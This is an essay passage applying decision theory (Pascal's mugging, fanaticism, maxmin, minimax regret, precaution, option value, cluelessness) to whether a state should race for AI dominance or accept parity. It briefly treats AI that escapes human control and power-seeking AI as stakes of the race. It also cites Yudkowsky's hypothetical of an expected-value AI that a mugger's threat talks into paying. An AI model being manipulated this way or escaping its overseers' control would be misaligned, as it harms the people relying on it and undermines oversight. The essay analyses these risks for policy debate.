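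The estimates of missiles and Iraqi weapons are easier to judge than estimates of the chance of war, because the weapons either existed or did not. An estimate of 200 missiles is wrong if there are four, but whether war breaks out cannot prove a 60% estimate wrong. Even a wrong count does not show that the analysts reasoned badly from the evidence they had.

Governments have also underestimated dangers. In the 1930s many British and French politicians misjudged how far Hitler would go. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been further along than Western intelligence believed, which helps explain why analysts in 2002 were so reluctant to take a lack of evidence as reassurance.

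Exaggerated estimates of a threat can also lead to appeasement. In 1937, British planners expected German bombing to kill some 600,000 people in 60 days, about ten times as many as it killed in all of the Second World War. That fear was one reason Britain appeased Hitler. It overestimated the danger from his air force but underestimated the danger from his intentions. An advocate of American dominance in AI can fairly answer the example of the missile gap with that of Munich, the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

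The American monopoly, the missile gap and Iraq can't show how often such estimates fail, because they are famous for estimates that failed. Three cases would be too few even if they had been chosen at random. If officials exaggerated only 37% of the dangers they described, three chosen at random would still all be exaggerations about one time in 20. The cases do show that an error can be very large, that agencies with opposed interests can make the same error, and that someone with nothing to gain can also be badly wrong.

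To measure how often an organisation's estimates are wrong, a researcher would need every estimate it made over a long period, including the accurate ones and those that were too low, along with the dangers it missed. Air Force Intelligence comes closest to having a usable record, because it greatly overestimated Soviet bombers and then Soviet missiles within about five years. Those errors were a good reason to distrust its next warning, but they are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be, because the missile forecast took its number and its picture of Soviet intentions from the bomber forecast.

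## Small probabilities and enormous stakes

A history of false alarms won't reassure someone who thinks the next danger is so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies acting. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the most famous argument of this kind in the seventeenth century, and philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal didn't try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing in God is the best bet. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out, a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists, while every other outcome has some finite value, good or bad. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

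| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞ |
| Do not believe | f₂ | f₃ | f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite |

The strength of the evidence for God makes no difference to this argument. Belief comes out infinitely better whether p is one in two or one in a trillion. Only someone who sets p at exactly zero, or declines to give a probability, can avoid the conclusion.

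The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie later extended the list to Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If several faiths each promise infinite happiness to their own followers alone, the wager supports all of them equally, though nobody can follow them all. Some defenders answer that people should then choose the god who most probably exists. That is sensible, but it requires evidence, which the wager had seemed to make unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also mentions Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If belief might bring either infinite happiness or infinite punishment, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

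Infinite values cause trouble for Pascal's wager even if only one god is considered. Someone who tosses a coin and believes only if it lands heads has a half chance of an infinite reward. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the toss has the same expected value as simply choosing to believe. So does going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance that the person ends up believing anyway. By the same arithmetic, a government facing an infinitely bad danger could toss a coin over whether to prevent it and do no worse in expected value than if it had chosen to prevent it.

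### Pascal's mugging

Finite stakes avoid these paradoxes but cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. He can name the number in a few symbols, but writing it out in digits would take far more material than the universe contains. The threat is absurdly improbable. But adding one more symbol makes the number of victims unimaginably larger, while the story becomes only slightly more complicated and so, on one common way of assigning probabilities, only slightly less likely. The expected number of deaths soon outweighs any ordinary concern. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that took expected values literally would pay the five dollars.

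He also saw why rival threats might not rescue the victim. Infinite rewards from opposing gods are easy to treat as cancelling out, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, even a tiny difference in probability determines the result of the calculation.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise he made at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, compared with one for the wallet's contents, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

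In Pascal's mugging, the mugger gets his victim to state a probability before he names the reward, so he can make the reward large enough to outweigh any doubt. An advocate with something to gain can do something similar. If an audience doubts that China will pull ahead in AI, he may have no further evidence that it will, but he can always describe a worse defeat, moving from a lost market to a lost war to permanent tyranny.

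Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, reply that Pascal overlooks the possibility that another stranger might give him the same reward for refusing. He has no reason to think this any less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. They add that the mugger's request for Pascal's wallet makes his story less believable, because someone with such powers would have little need for it.

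Under Hiller and Hasan's reply, people should still care about ordinary small risks. Driving a car is more likely to slightly increase the harm from climate change than to reduce it, so the two possibilities don't cancel out and the driver should count the difference. On their view, a risk matters, however small, if there is reason to think that an action changes it more in one direction than the other.

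### Pascalian arguments about AI

An argument is Pascalian when its stakes are so large that the quality of the probability estimate no longer matters. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misuse the term for arguments that merely have high stakes. One test is whether a speaker's advice would change if his probability were a thousand times smaller. Pascal's advice would not change, but a homeowner would not pay the same premium for fire insurance if fires became a thousand times rarer, so buying insurance is not Pascalian.

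The case for dominance takes this form when its advocates give permanent tyranny or extinction almost unlimited weight. If nothing could be worse than an endless AI dictatorship, any chance of preventing one would justify almost any action, including war. Cheney's rule that a 1% chance called for the same response as a certainty came close to this. Amodei's phrase "too terrible to contemplate", which he used without giving a probability, could support the same reasoning, but his later proposals don't follow it. He would have democracies give up some of their lead to improve safety, which means accepting a somewhat greater risk that a rival catches up, so he doesn't give Chinese domination unlimited weight.

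*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how officials might reason in the Pascalian way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had taken out his advertisement about winning "the AI War" that January. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. They warn that similar thinking in an AI race could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare the result to a worldwide game of Russian roulette. If two powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With four powers, it would be 34%.

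Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a story about the first atomic test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk would be acceptable. Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower than that. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. With today's population of roughly eight billion, his limit would mean an expected 24,000 deaths, and a 10% risk would mean 800 million. They want governments to stay near Compton's figure. That would be hard to do for AI because nobody can calculate the risk from a superintelligence to within a few parts in a million, whereas physicists could calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads.

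An official who accepts a 10% risk of losing control of AI is not necessarily making a Pascalian argument. Suppose that losing control means extinction and that racing would remove all risk of rival domination. If holding back made defeat certain, racing would be worth the risk as long as defeat was more than a tenth as bad as extinction, which many people would accept. If holding back led to a 20% chance of defeat, defeat would have to be more than half as bad as extinction, and with a 1% chance, more than ten times as bad. As defeat becomes less likely, it has to be worse to justify racing, and the argument becomes Pascalian when the official treats defeat as worse simply to keep his conclusion. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, avoids this problem by assuming that a state that declines to race faces "guaranteed defeat", but few real estimates of the risk of rival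 domination would support that assumption.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a bid for monopoly without relying on tiny probabilities. They think loss of control is likely if people let AI systems run AI research at full speed entirely on their own. They also expect China to attack or sabotage an American project to build superintelligence, since satellites could easily find it. They propose that states deter such projects by threatening to disable them.

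Critics of dominance can argue in the Pascalian way too. Rendall and colleagues write that, given the possible harm, it would be foolish to ignore expert warnings about AI "even if one thinks they are probably unfounded". Diderot's objection to Pascal, that an imam could reason the same way, applies here too. An advocate of dominance could use the same argument for heeding warnings about China instead of warnings about misalignment.

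Warnings described as "probably unfounded" could have anything from a one-in-a-billion to a 40% chance of being right, and how much anyone should do about them depends on where in that range the chance falls. Rendall and colleagues offer evidence that it is near the top. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also answer the political scientist James Fearon, who asked how anyone could usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily unlikely, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This rebuts one argument for a low probability but isn't evidence for a high one.

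### When either choice could bring disaster

Pascal's table gives believing no way to end in disaster. A bid for dominance could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also cause one, by provoking a war or by rushing the development of an AI that escapes control. Let a be the chance that seeking dominance averts a disaster that would otherwise happen, and b the chance that it causes an equally bad one. If S is the size of the disaster and c the ordinary cost of the policy in money, trade and goodwill, the expected value of seeking dominance is

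S × (a − b) − c

As S grows, c matters less and less, until the result depends only on whether a is greater than b. Suppose the evidence shows only that a and b each lie between 0.01% and 1%. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, ignoring c, for a disaster that kills eight billion people and for one a thousand times as bad, which is how someone might count the loss of future generations.

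| a | b | Eight billion lives at stake | A thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 79.2 million saved | 79.2 billion saved |
| 0.11% | 0.10% | 800,000 saved | 800 million saved |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 79.2 million lost | 79.2 billion lost |

All four rows are consistent with the evidence. Raising the stakes increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, but does not show which to expect. An advocate who says that humanity's survival depends on American dominance may be right about the stakes, but someone who says that survival depends on avoiding a race can make an equally strong case.

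The second row shows Yudkowsky's problem in a realistic setting. A person who thinks a is 0.11% and b is 0.10% gets an overwhelming recommendation from a difference of one part in 10,000, which is too small for any survey or intelligence report to detect. Someone who insists on a single best guess and has no reason to favour either side should set a equal to b, as Hiller and Hasan would. The decision then depends on ordinary costs, which count against an expensive bid for dominance.

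Two kinds of argument could settle whether the expected value of seeking dominance is positive or negative. One is evidence that the ranges for a and b don't overlap, for example that a is at least 2% and b is at most 1%. The other is a large difference between the disasters. If the disaster averted were more than 100 times as bad as the one caused, seeking dominance would be better throughout the range, because even a 0.01% chance of averting the first would outweigh a 1% chance of causing the second. But advocates mostly say that dominance would prevent tyranny or war, while the worst thing it might cause is extinction, so they would have to believe that tyranny or war is more than 100 times as bad as extinction.

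### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Many people respond to the mugger that some chances are too small to count. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people treat any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a similar policy. He argues that maximising expected value works over a very long series of gambles, which leaves time for rare wins, but that each of us has only one fairly short life. A person who keeps making sacrifices for tiny chances of an enormous prize will almost certainly die without winning it.

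By contrast, Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure thing. Wilkinson calls this view fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bednets, but he thinks the reasons for trusting it are weak.

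He answers Monton by distinguishing a single life from the whole world. Countless people make moral decisions, so even if each gambles only a few times, some of the gambles will succeed. This reply works better for charity than for a bid to dominate AI, which isn't one of countless small decisions. If the bid ended in extinction, there would be no later gambles to make up the loss.

Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism includes an argument from Nick Beckstead. Almost everyone prefers a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives to saving one life for certain. Cutting the chance by another millionth of itself while enormously increasing the number of lives seems better again. After about 4.6 million such steps the chance of saving anybody is below 1%, and after 21 million it is below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life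 for certain. Wilkinson admits that a critic could deny that every step is an improvement. He thinks other consequences of rejecting fanaticism are harder to accept, including that the right choice today may depend on how life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every position has a drawback. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure benefit, however great, for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes refuse an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who denies this may judge each change in a series to be an improvement but not the series as a whole.

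Whether a risk falls below a cut-off like Buffon's also depends on how finely someone divides it. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe over 75 years is about two in a million per day. Someone who ignored every daily risk below one in 10,000 would ignore the entire 5%. Hiller and Hasan avoid this by asking whether an action changes the total risk. Stepping away from a man who may be about to hit you lowers your total risk, even though the chance of a blow in any quadrillionth of a second is negligible.

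### Whether the charge fits

The probabilities in the debate about AI are mostly far larger than the ones that trouble philosophers. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI this century is among the lower published estimates, but it is 38 trillion times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger. Other medians for AI catastrophe or great-power war reach 10% or more. Wilkinson, who would act on chances much smaller than these, describes 1% as "not so low" and cites experiments in which people wrongly treated it as zero. In one, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

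So critics who dismiss fear of Chinese domination as a Pascal's wager, and advocates who dismiss fear of misalignment the same way, have usually picked the wrong objection. A better objection is often that the probability is poorly supported. An estimate of 10% may come from a long record of similar events or from a guess about a technology that nobody has built. Either way, 10% is large enough to act on if it is right. But the guess could easily have been 0.1% or 30%, and someone who would give the same advice at all three figures is relying on the stakes alone.

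Another good objection is that a policy may barely change a large probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance of Chinese domination, that such domination would be 0.3 times as bad as extinction, and that looser copyright rules for training data, which OpenAI wanted, would reduce the chance by a thousandth of its value. The rules would then cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points. Multiplied by 0.3 and by eight billion lives, that is equivalent to saving 120,000 lives, which seems to outweigh anything that authors and publishers could lose. But if the same rules sped up AI development enough to add 0.0015 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the entire benefit would disappear. Although 5% is not a tiny probability, the argument for this particular policy is Pascalian because it depends on a tiny change in that probability, and nobody can measure either that change or the added risk of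 extinction.

The same objection applies to critics who cite a 10% risk of misalignment to support every measure that might slow AI down. It has less force against measures that are unlikely to backfire. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so sharing seems unlikely to cause a disaster as large as the one it might prevent. It could still speed up the race, because methods that make AI more reliable could also make it more useful. A bid for a decisive advantage can backfire in much more obvious ways, such as by provoking an attack from the rival it was meant to defeat.

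## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

An expected-value calculation gives a 10% estimate the same weight whether it comes from a long record or a guess. Economists and philosophers have proposed other rules for people who distrust their probabilities. Even if those rules favour caution, they may not settle the argument over AI, because both sides can describe their own policy as the cautious one.

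### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. A fire insurer faces risk, because it covers thousands of houses and knows roughly how many will burn. A government deciding whether to seek a decisive advantage in AI faces uncertainty, because there is no record of earlier attempts. Great-power war is somewhere in between, because Clare could count wars over five centuries, but none began because one state was about to disarm all the others with AI.

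Researchers now call the more severe cases deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a definition in which people under deep uncertainty either can list several plausible possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood, or know only that they do not know.

Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at RAND, showed that many people treat uncertainty differently from risk. In one of his examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player wins $100 for drawing the colour he bets on. Most people Ellsberg asked would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, which suggests they think red is less than 50% likely in the second. But they would also rather bet on black from the first urn, which suggests they think the same about black. The two probabilities must add up to 100%,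 so no single probability of red explains both preferences.

These preferences break the axioms of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. When Ellsberg tried his examples on leading theorists, several of them, including Savage, broke the axioms and kept to their choices after reflection. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect it to happen.

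One way to describe their state of mind is with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who has read the forecasts of extinction from AI might likewise accept every probability from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, without settling on one. Deciding what to do then requires a rule for using the set.

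### Five rules and one table

The losses below are illustrative, with 0 the best outcome and 100 the worst.

| | A: alignment easy, rival aggressive | B: alignment easy, rival cautious | C: alignment hard, rival aggressive | D: alignment hard, rival cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek dominance | 10 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Accept parity | 60 | 5 | 85 | 30 |

If alignment is hard, a rush for dominance probably ends in loss of control whatever the rival does. If alignment is easy, dominance works well against an aggressive rival but gives up some useful cooperation with a cautious one. Parity with a cautious rival does little harm if alignment is easy, and leaves time for joint safety work if it is hard. An aggressive rival, though, could use that time to gain a decisive advantage, or it could lose control of its own AI.

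Five rules for choosing between the rows are:

- Expected value with a best guess: give each state one probability, and choose the option with the smallest expected loss.
- Maximin: choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. The name comes from maximising the minimum gain.
- Maxmin expected utility: take a set of probability assignments, calculate each option's expected loss under every one of them, and choose the option whose greatest expected loss is smallest.
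- Minimax regret: an option's regret in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that state. Choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.
- Robust satisficing: decide how large a loss is acceptable, and choose the option that stays within that limit across the widest range of states or probability assignments.

The next table shows the result of each rule and one change that would reverse it. For maxmin expected utility, the set contains every probability assignment that gives state A between 20% and 60% and splits the rest equally among the other three states.

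| Rule and what it compares | Dominance | Parity | Better | A change that reverses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, all states equally likely | 52.5 | 45 | Parity | A is 60% likely, the rest split equally: 32.7 against 52 |
| Maximin: worst loss | 90 | 85 | Parity | Parity loses 95 in C |
| Maxmin expected utility: greatest expected loss | 55.3 | 52 | Parity | A is at least 30% likely: 49.7 against 52 |
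| Minimax regret: greatest regret | 60 | 50 | Parity | Parity loses 75 in A: 60 against 65 |
| Robust satisficing: states with a loss of 60 or less | 2 | 3 | Parity | The limit is 25: 2 states against 1 |

When every state is given the same probability, the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose an analyst splits "aggressive" into a rival that wants only Taiwan and a rival that wants to rule the world, and leaves the losses unchanged. There are now six states, four of them with an aggressive rival. If all six are equally likely, the expected loss is 51.7 for dominance and 54.2 for parity, so dominance is better, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about China.

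Maximin needs no probabilities, but it makes the decision depend entirely on C, where both policies are disastrous and their losses differ by only five points. The differences of 60 points in D and 50 in A don't affect the choice. Few people would claim to know the losses in C precisely enough to say whether parity's is 85 or 95.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for a rule between expected value and maximin. It ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability assignments. If the set contains only one assignment, the rule is the same as expected value, and if it contains every possible assignment, the rule is the same as maximin. The rule also accounts for Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red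 than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The rule gives the same preferences, because the lowest possible chance of winning is one in three for red and zero for black, while it is two in three for "black or yellow" and one in three for "red or yellow".

Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives the most extreme probabilities too much power. In the debate over AI, interested parties could exploit this. Parity is better when the probability of A ranges from 20% to 60%, but if a defence contractor persuaded the government to extend the range to 80%, parity's greatest expected loss would rise from 52 to 56, and dominance would be better. A critic could push the other way by getting the government to accept an estimate of 10%. Under maxmin expected utility, one extreme forecast among twenty could determine the choice, though it would hardly change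 an average.

Ellsberg proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of the expected loss under a best guess and the greatest expected loss in the set, with more weight on the best guess the more confident someone is in it. With a best guess of 40% for A, the expected loss is 44 for dominance and 48 for parity, while the greatest expected losses are still 55.3 and 52. Dominance is then better if the best guess gets more than about 45% of the weight. The rule lets people express doubt about their best guess, but they still have to quantify that doubt.

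Minimax regret favours parity even if parity's loss in C rises to 95, because its regret there is only 5. But regret depends on which options are considered. If someone added a third plan too reckless for anyone to adopt, which lost nothing in A and 100 everywhere else, parity's greatest regret would rise from 50 to 60. Dominance's is also 60, so the rule would no longer favour parity.

The table also assumes that the American choice doesn't affect which state occurs. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and the rival is 80% likely to be aggressive under either policy. The expected loss is then 51 for dominance and 61.5 for parity. But someone who thinks a race would provoke China might expect American restraint to cut the chance of an aggressive rival to 30%, and parity's expected loss would then fall to 34. Maximin and minimax regret can't account for this effect, because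 neither uses probabilities.

So every rule depends on a disputed judgement about the losses, the range of probabilities or the acceptable limit. Before the changes, parity won every comparison only because of the numbers in the table. Uncertainty does not by itself favour restraint, because people are uncertain both about whether a race would end in loss of control and about what an aggressive rival would do under parity.

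### What counts as good enough

Robust satisficing has the most practical history of the five rules. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends it when trying to get the best result would be self-deception. Around the turn of the century, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND built a related method called Robust Decision Making, in which analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which each policy fails. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and the two together across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The combined policy did better than the tax alone if, for example, people's preferences varied and they learned about new technology by adopting it.

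Nobody has a model of alignment and great-power politics that deserves as much trust, but looking for the states in which each policy fails is useful without one. In the table, dominance fails when alignment is hard and parity fails when the rival is aggressive, so an analyst will look for a third policy. Suppose that a modest lead, which leaves China's nuclear deterrent alone, would lose 30, 10, 87 and 45 in the four states. It keeps the loss to 50 or less in three states, whereas dominance and parity each do so in two, and its greatest regret is only 20. An advocate of dominance could reply that a half-hearted bid would provoke China without defeating it, in which case the modest lead's loss in state A would be closer to parity's 60.

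Lempert and colleagues usually measure success by regret, and count a strategy as robust if its regret is small in many plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit on the loss itself, partly because regret can be zero even in a catastrophe. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every strategy would have zero regret. In state C, parity has zero regret but a loss of 85, so an analyst who looked only at regret would count it as a success.

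Their other reason for using a fixed limit is that the list of options should not affect the result. An older rule, by Martin Starr, favours the option that is best across the largest share of the probability range. If A's chance is between 20% and 60%, dominance is best across 63% of the range and parity across 37%. But if analysts divide dominance equally into an American version and an allied version, each is best across only about 31.5%, and parity wins. Two similar candidates can split a majority in an election in the same way. A fixed limit works like a ballot on which voters can approve of several candidates, so similar options don't take votes from each other.

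This solves the problem of similar options, but the result depends heavily on the limit. If the highest acceptable expected loss is 52, parity is acceptable across the whole range and dominance only when A's chance is above about 26%. If the limit is 45, parity is acceptable only up to 25% and dominance above about 38%, so dominance is acceptable across far more of the range than parity is.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the rule reintroduces the probabilities it was meant to avoid. Saying that an option is acceptable across "more" of a range requires measuring the range. Treating every value between 20% and 60% as equally likely amounts to giving A a 40% chance, and expected value would then favour dominance. A defender can answer that a set of probabilities may simply be the right response to vague evidence, rather than a list of candidates of which one is true, so measuring its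 parts doesn't assign them probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this reply harder to accept when an analyst counts states of the world, as in the last row of the results table, because exactly one of those states is true.

### Precaution when both options are dangerous

Precautionary principles come mainly from environmental policy. A weak version holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to guard against serious harm. A strong version treats the mere possibility of serious harm as a reason to act. The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that a principle of avoiding any possible catastrophe can defeat itself, because the precaution may also lead to one. Arguments for AI hegemony face this difficulty, since seeking dominance is a precaution against a rival and accepting parity is a precaution against misalignment.

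Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the cases in which people should use maximin. He adapted conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to give them little weight.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
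- The other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic threats and not mere fantasies.

The choice between dominance and parity meets the first condition fairly well, except perhaps for war. It clearly fails the second. Maximin favours parity, which guarantees only a loss no worse than 85, and everyone should care about the difference between losing 85 and losing 5. The third condition holds, since dominance can lead to a loss of 90, but this matters only if the cautious option avoids such outcomes, and parity can lead to a loss of 85. Whether the fourth holds depends on whom one believes. Someone who agrees with the sceptics that AI will change the world slowly may doubt that either misaligned superintelligence or a decisive advantage is a realistic threat this century.

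Gardiner's conditions could apply if the facts were different. If inspections and a secure nuclear deterrent kept the loss from parity below 20 in every state of the world, while dominance could still lead to a loss of 90, the principle would be a strong reason for parity. If a country already had a safe and lasting lead that put nobody under pressure to hurry, the principle might favour keeping that lead. An advocate on either side who appeals to precaution therefore has to show first that his own policy is safe.

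Others doubt that Gardiner has found the right principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the principle fails to capture people's intuitions even about the main environmental cases, and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) concludes that risk aversion supports precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does. If so, a cautious person has a reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when the probabilities are well known. They still have to work out which policy's worst outcomes are worse.

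### The value of waiting

A different argument for restraint is that a government can start a race later but may be unable to undo one. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area or preserve it for now. Development is hard to reverse, and people may learn more about the area's value later. Preserving the area lets a planner use that knowledge, an advantage economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner with no aversion to risk should subtract this value from the expected benefits of development.

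The table of losses shows how much such knowledge might be worth. If all four states are equally likely, parity is the better choice now, with an expected loss of 45. Suppose the government could keep to parity for a year without adding to its losses, learn which state it is in, and then choose. It would seek dominance in A and accept parity in B, C and D, for an expected loss of (10 + 5 + 85 + 30) ÷ 4, or 32.5. The knowledge is therefore worth 12.5 points. Learning only whether alignment is hard would be worth 8.75 points, and learning only whether the rival is aggressive would be worth 11.25. But the rival's aggressiveness is harder to determine, because evaluators inside AI companies can't learn what Beijing intends.

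Waiting can also close off options. Suppose that an aggressive rival catches up during the year, so that seeking dominance in A loses 40 instead of 10. With equal probabilities, the expected loss from waiting is 40, which is still better than 45. But if A is 60% likely, the expected loss is still 40 from waiting and only 32.7 from seeking dominance immediately. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could be decisive, so he would say that a year's delay might lose the option for good. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Ding does, has time to wait.

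Some measures preserve options under either view. Research into how inspectors could verify a treaty makes an agreement possible without requiring one. Protecting models from theft preserves a lead without necessarily speeding up development. A crash programme to build superintelligence preserves far fewer options, because a system that escapes control might be impossible to recall.

### Cluelessness

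Some philosophers have a deeper worry, that nobody can tell whether an action with such distant effects does good or harm overall. Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one. In her easy example, someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and perhaps whether a dictator lives in the next century. But not helping is equally likely to have that effect, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and the person should help.

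Greaves calls the hard version complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children affects population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. She also mentions a government's decision whether to go to war.

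A bid for dominance fits the description well. Export controls may slow Chinese AI or spur China to make its own chips, and the race for a lead may use up the time the lead was meant to provide. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments don't mirror each other. This matters for anyone who treats the chances that seeking dominance will avert a disaster or cause one as equal because they can't tell which is more likely. In Greaves's view, no plausible principle requires equal probabilities just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

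She considers several ways to choose with a set of probabilities instead. A liberal rule permits an option unless some other option is better under every assignment in the set. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better under any assignment. In the table, dominance has a smaller expected loss than parity if A's chance is above about 35%, and a larger one if it is below. If the set includes chances from 20% to 60%, the liberal rule permits both policies and the restrictive rule forbids both, so neither rule helps a government that has to choose one.

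Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also meets her three conditions, and most people make these choices using their judgement. Perhaps governments should do the same. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, critics of dominance face the problem too, since the distant effects of parity are no easier to foresee.

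### The defence of a best guess

Given these difficulties, some philosophers prefer to keep using expected value. John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate change, accepts that the evidence doesn't determine precise probabilities, but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". The main objection is that a policy can look best under one guess and be disastrous under others that the evidence equally allows. For example, dominance is 19 points better with A at 60%, but 11 points worse with A at 20%.

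Knight's distinction supports critics of expected value less than they might think. He thought that for a single decision, considered on its own, it makes no practical difference whether a person can measure the uncertainty, because either way the person forms an opinion of the odds and acts on it. An insurer's gains and losses even out over thousands of policies, but a country makes at most a few attempts at a decisive advantage in AI. Even an accurate estimate of a 10% risk would not protect it from a single bad outcome.

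Adam Elga argues that the alternatives can lead to plainly inconsistent choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who thinks that the chance of a certain event is somewhere between 10% and 80%. She knows in advance that she will get two offers, one straight after the other:

| | The event happens | It does not happen | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
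| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5.00 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5.00 |

If she applies maxmin expected utility to each bet separately, she refuses both and gives up the guaranteed $5 from accepting both. Anyone who assigns a single probability would accept at least one of them, since the first is a good bet if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%.

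A government could make the same mistake. Suppose that better protection for data centres would reduce losses by 15 points if China is aggressive but increase them by 10 if it is cautious, while a joint research programme would reduce losses by 15 points if China is cautious but increase them by 10 if it is aggressive. A ministry that judged each proposal separately by its worst expected result might reject both, although together they would reduce losses by 5 points in either case.

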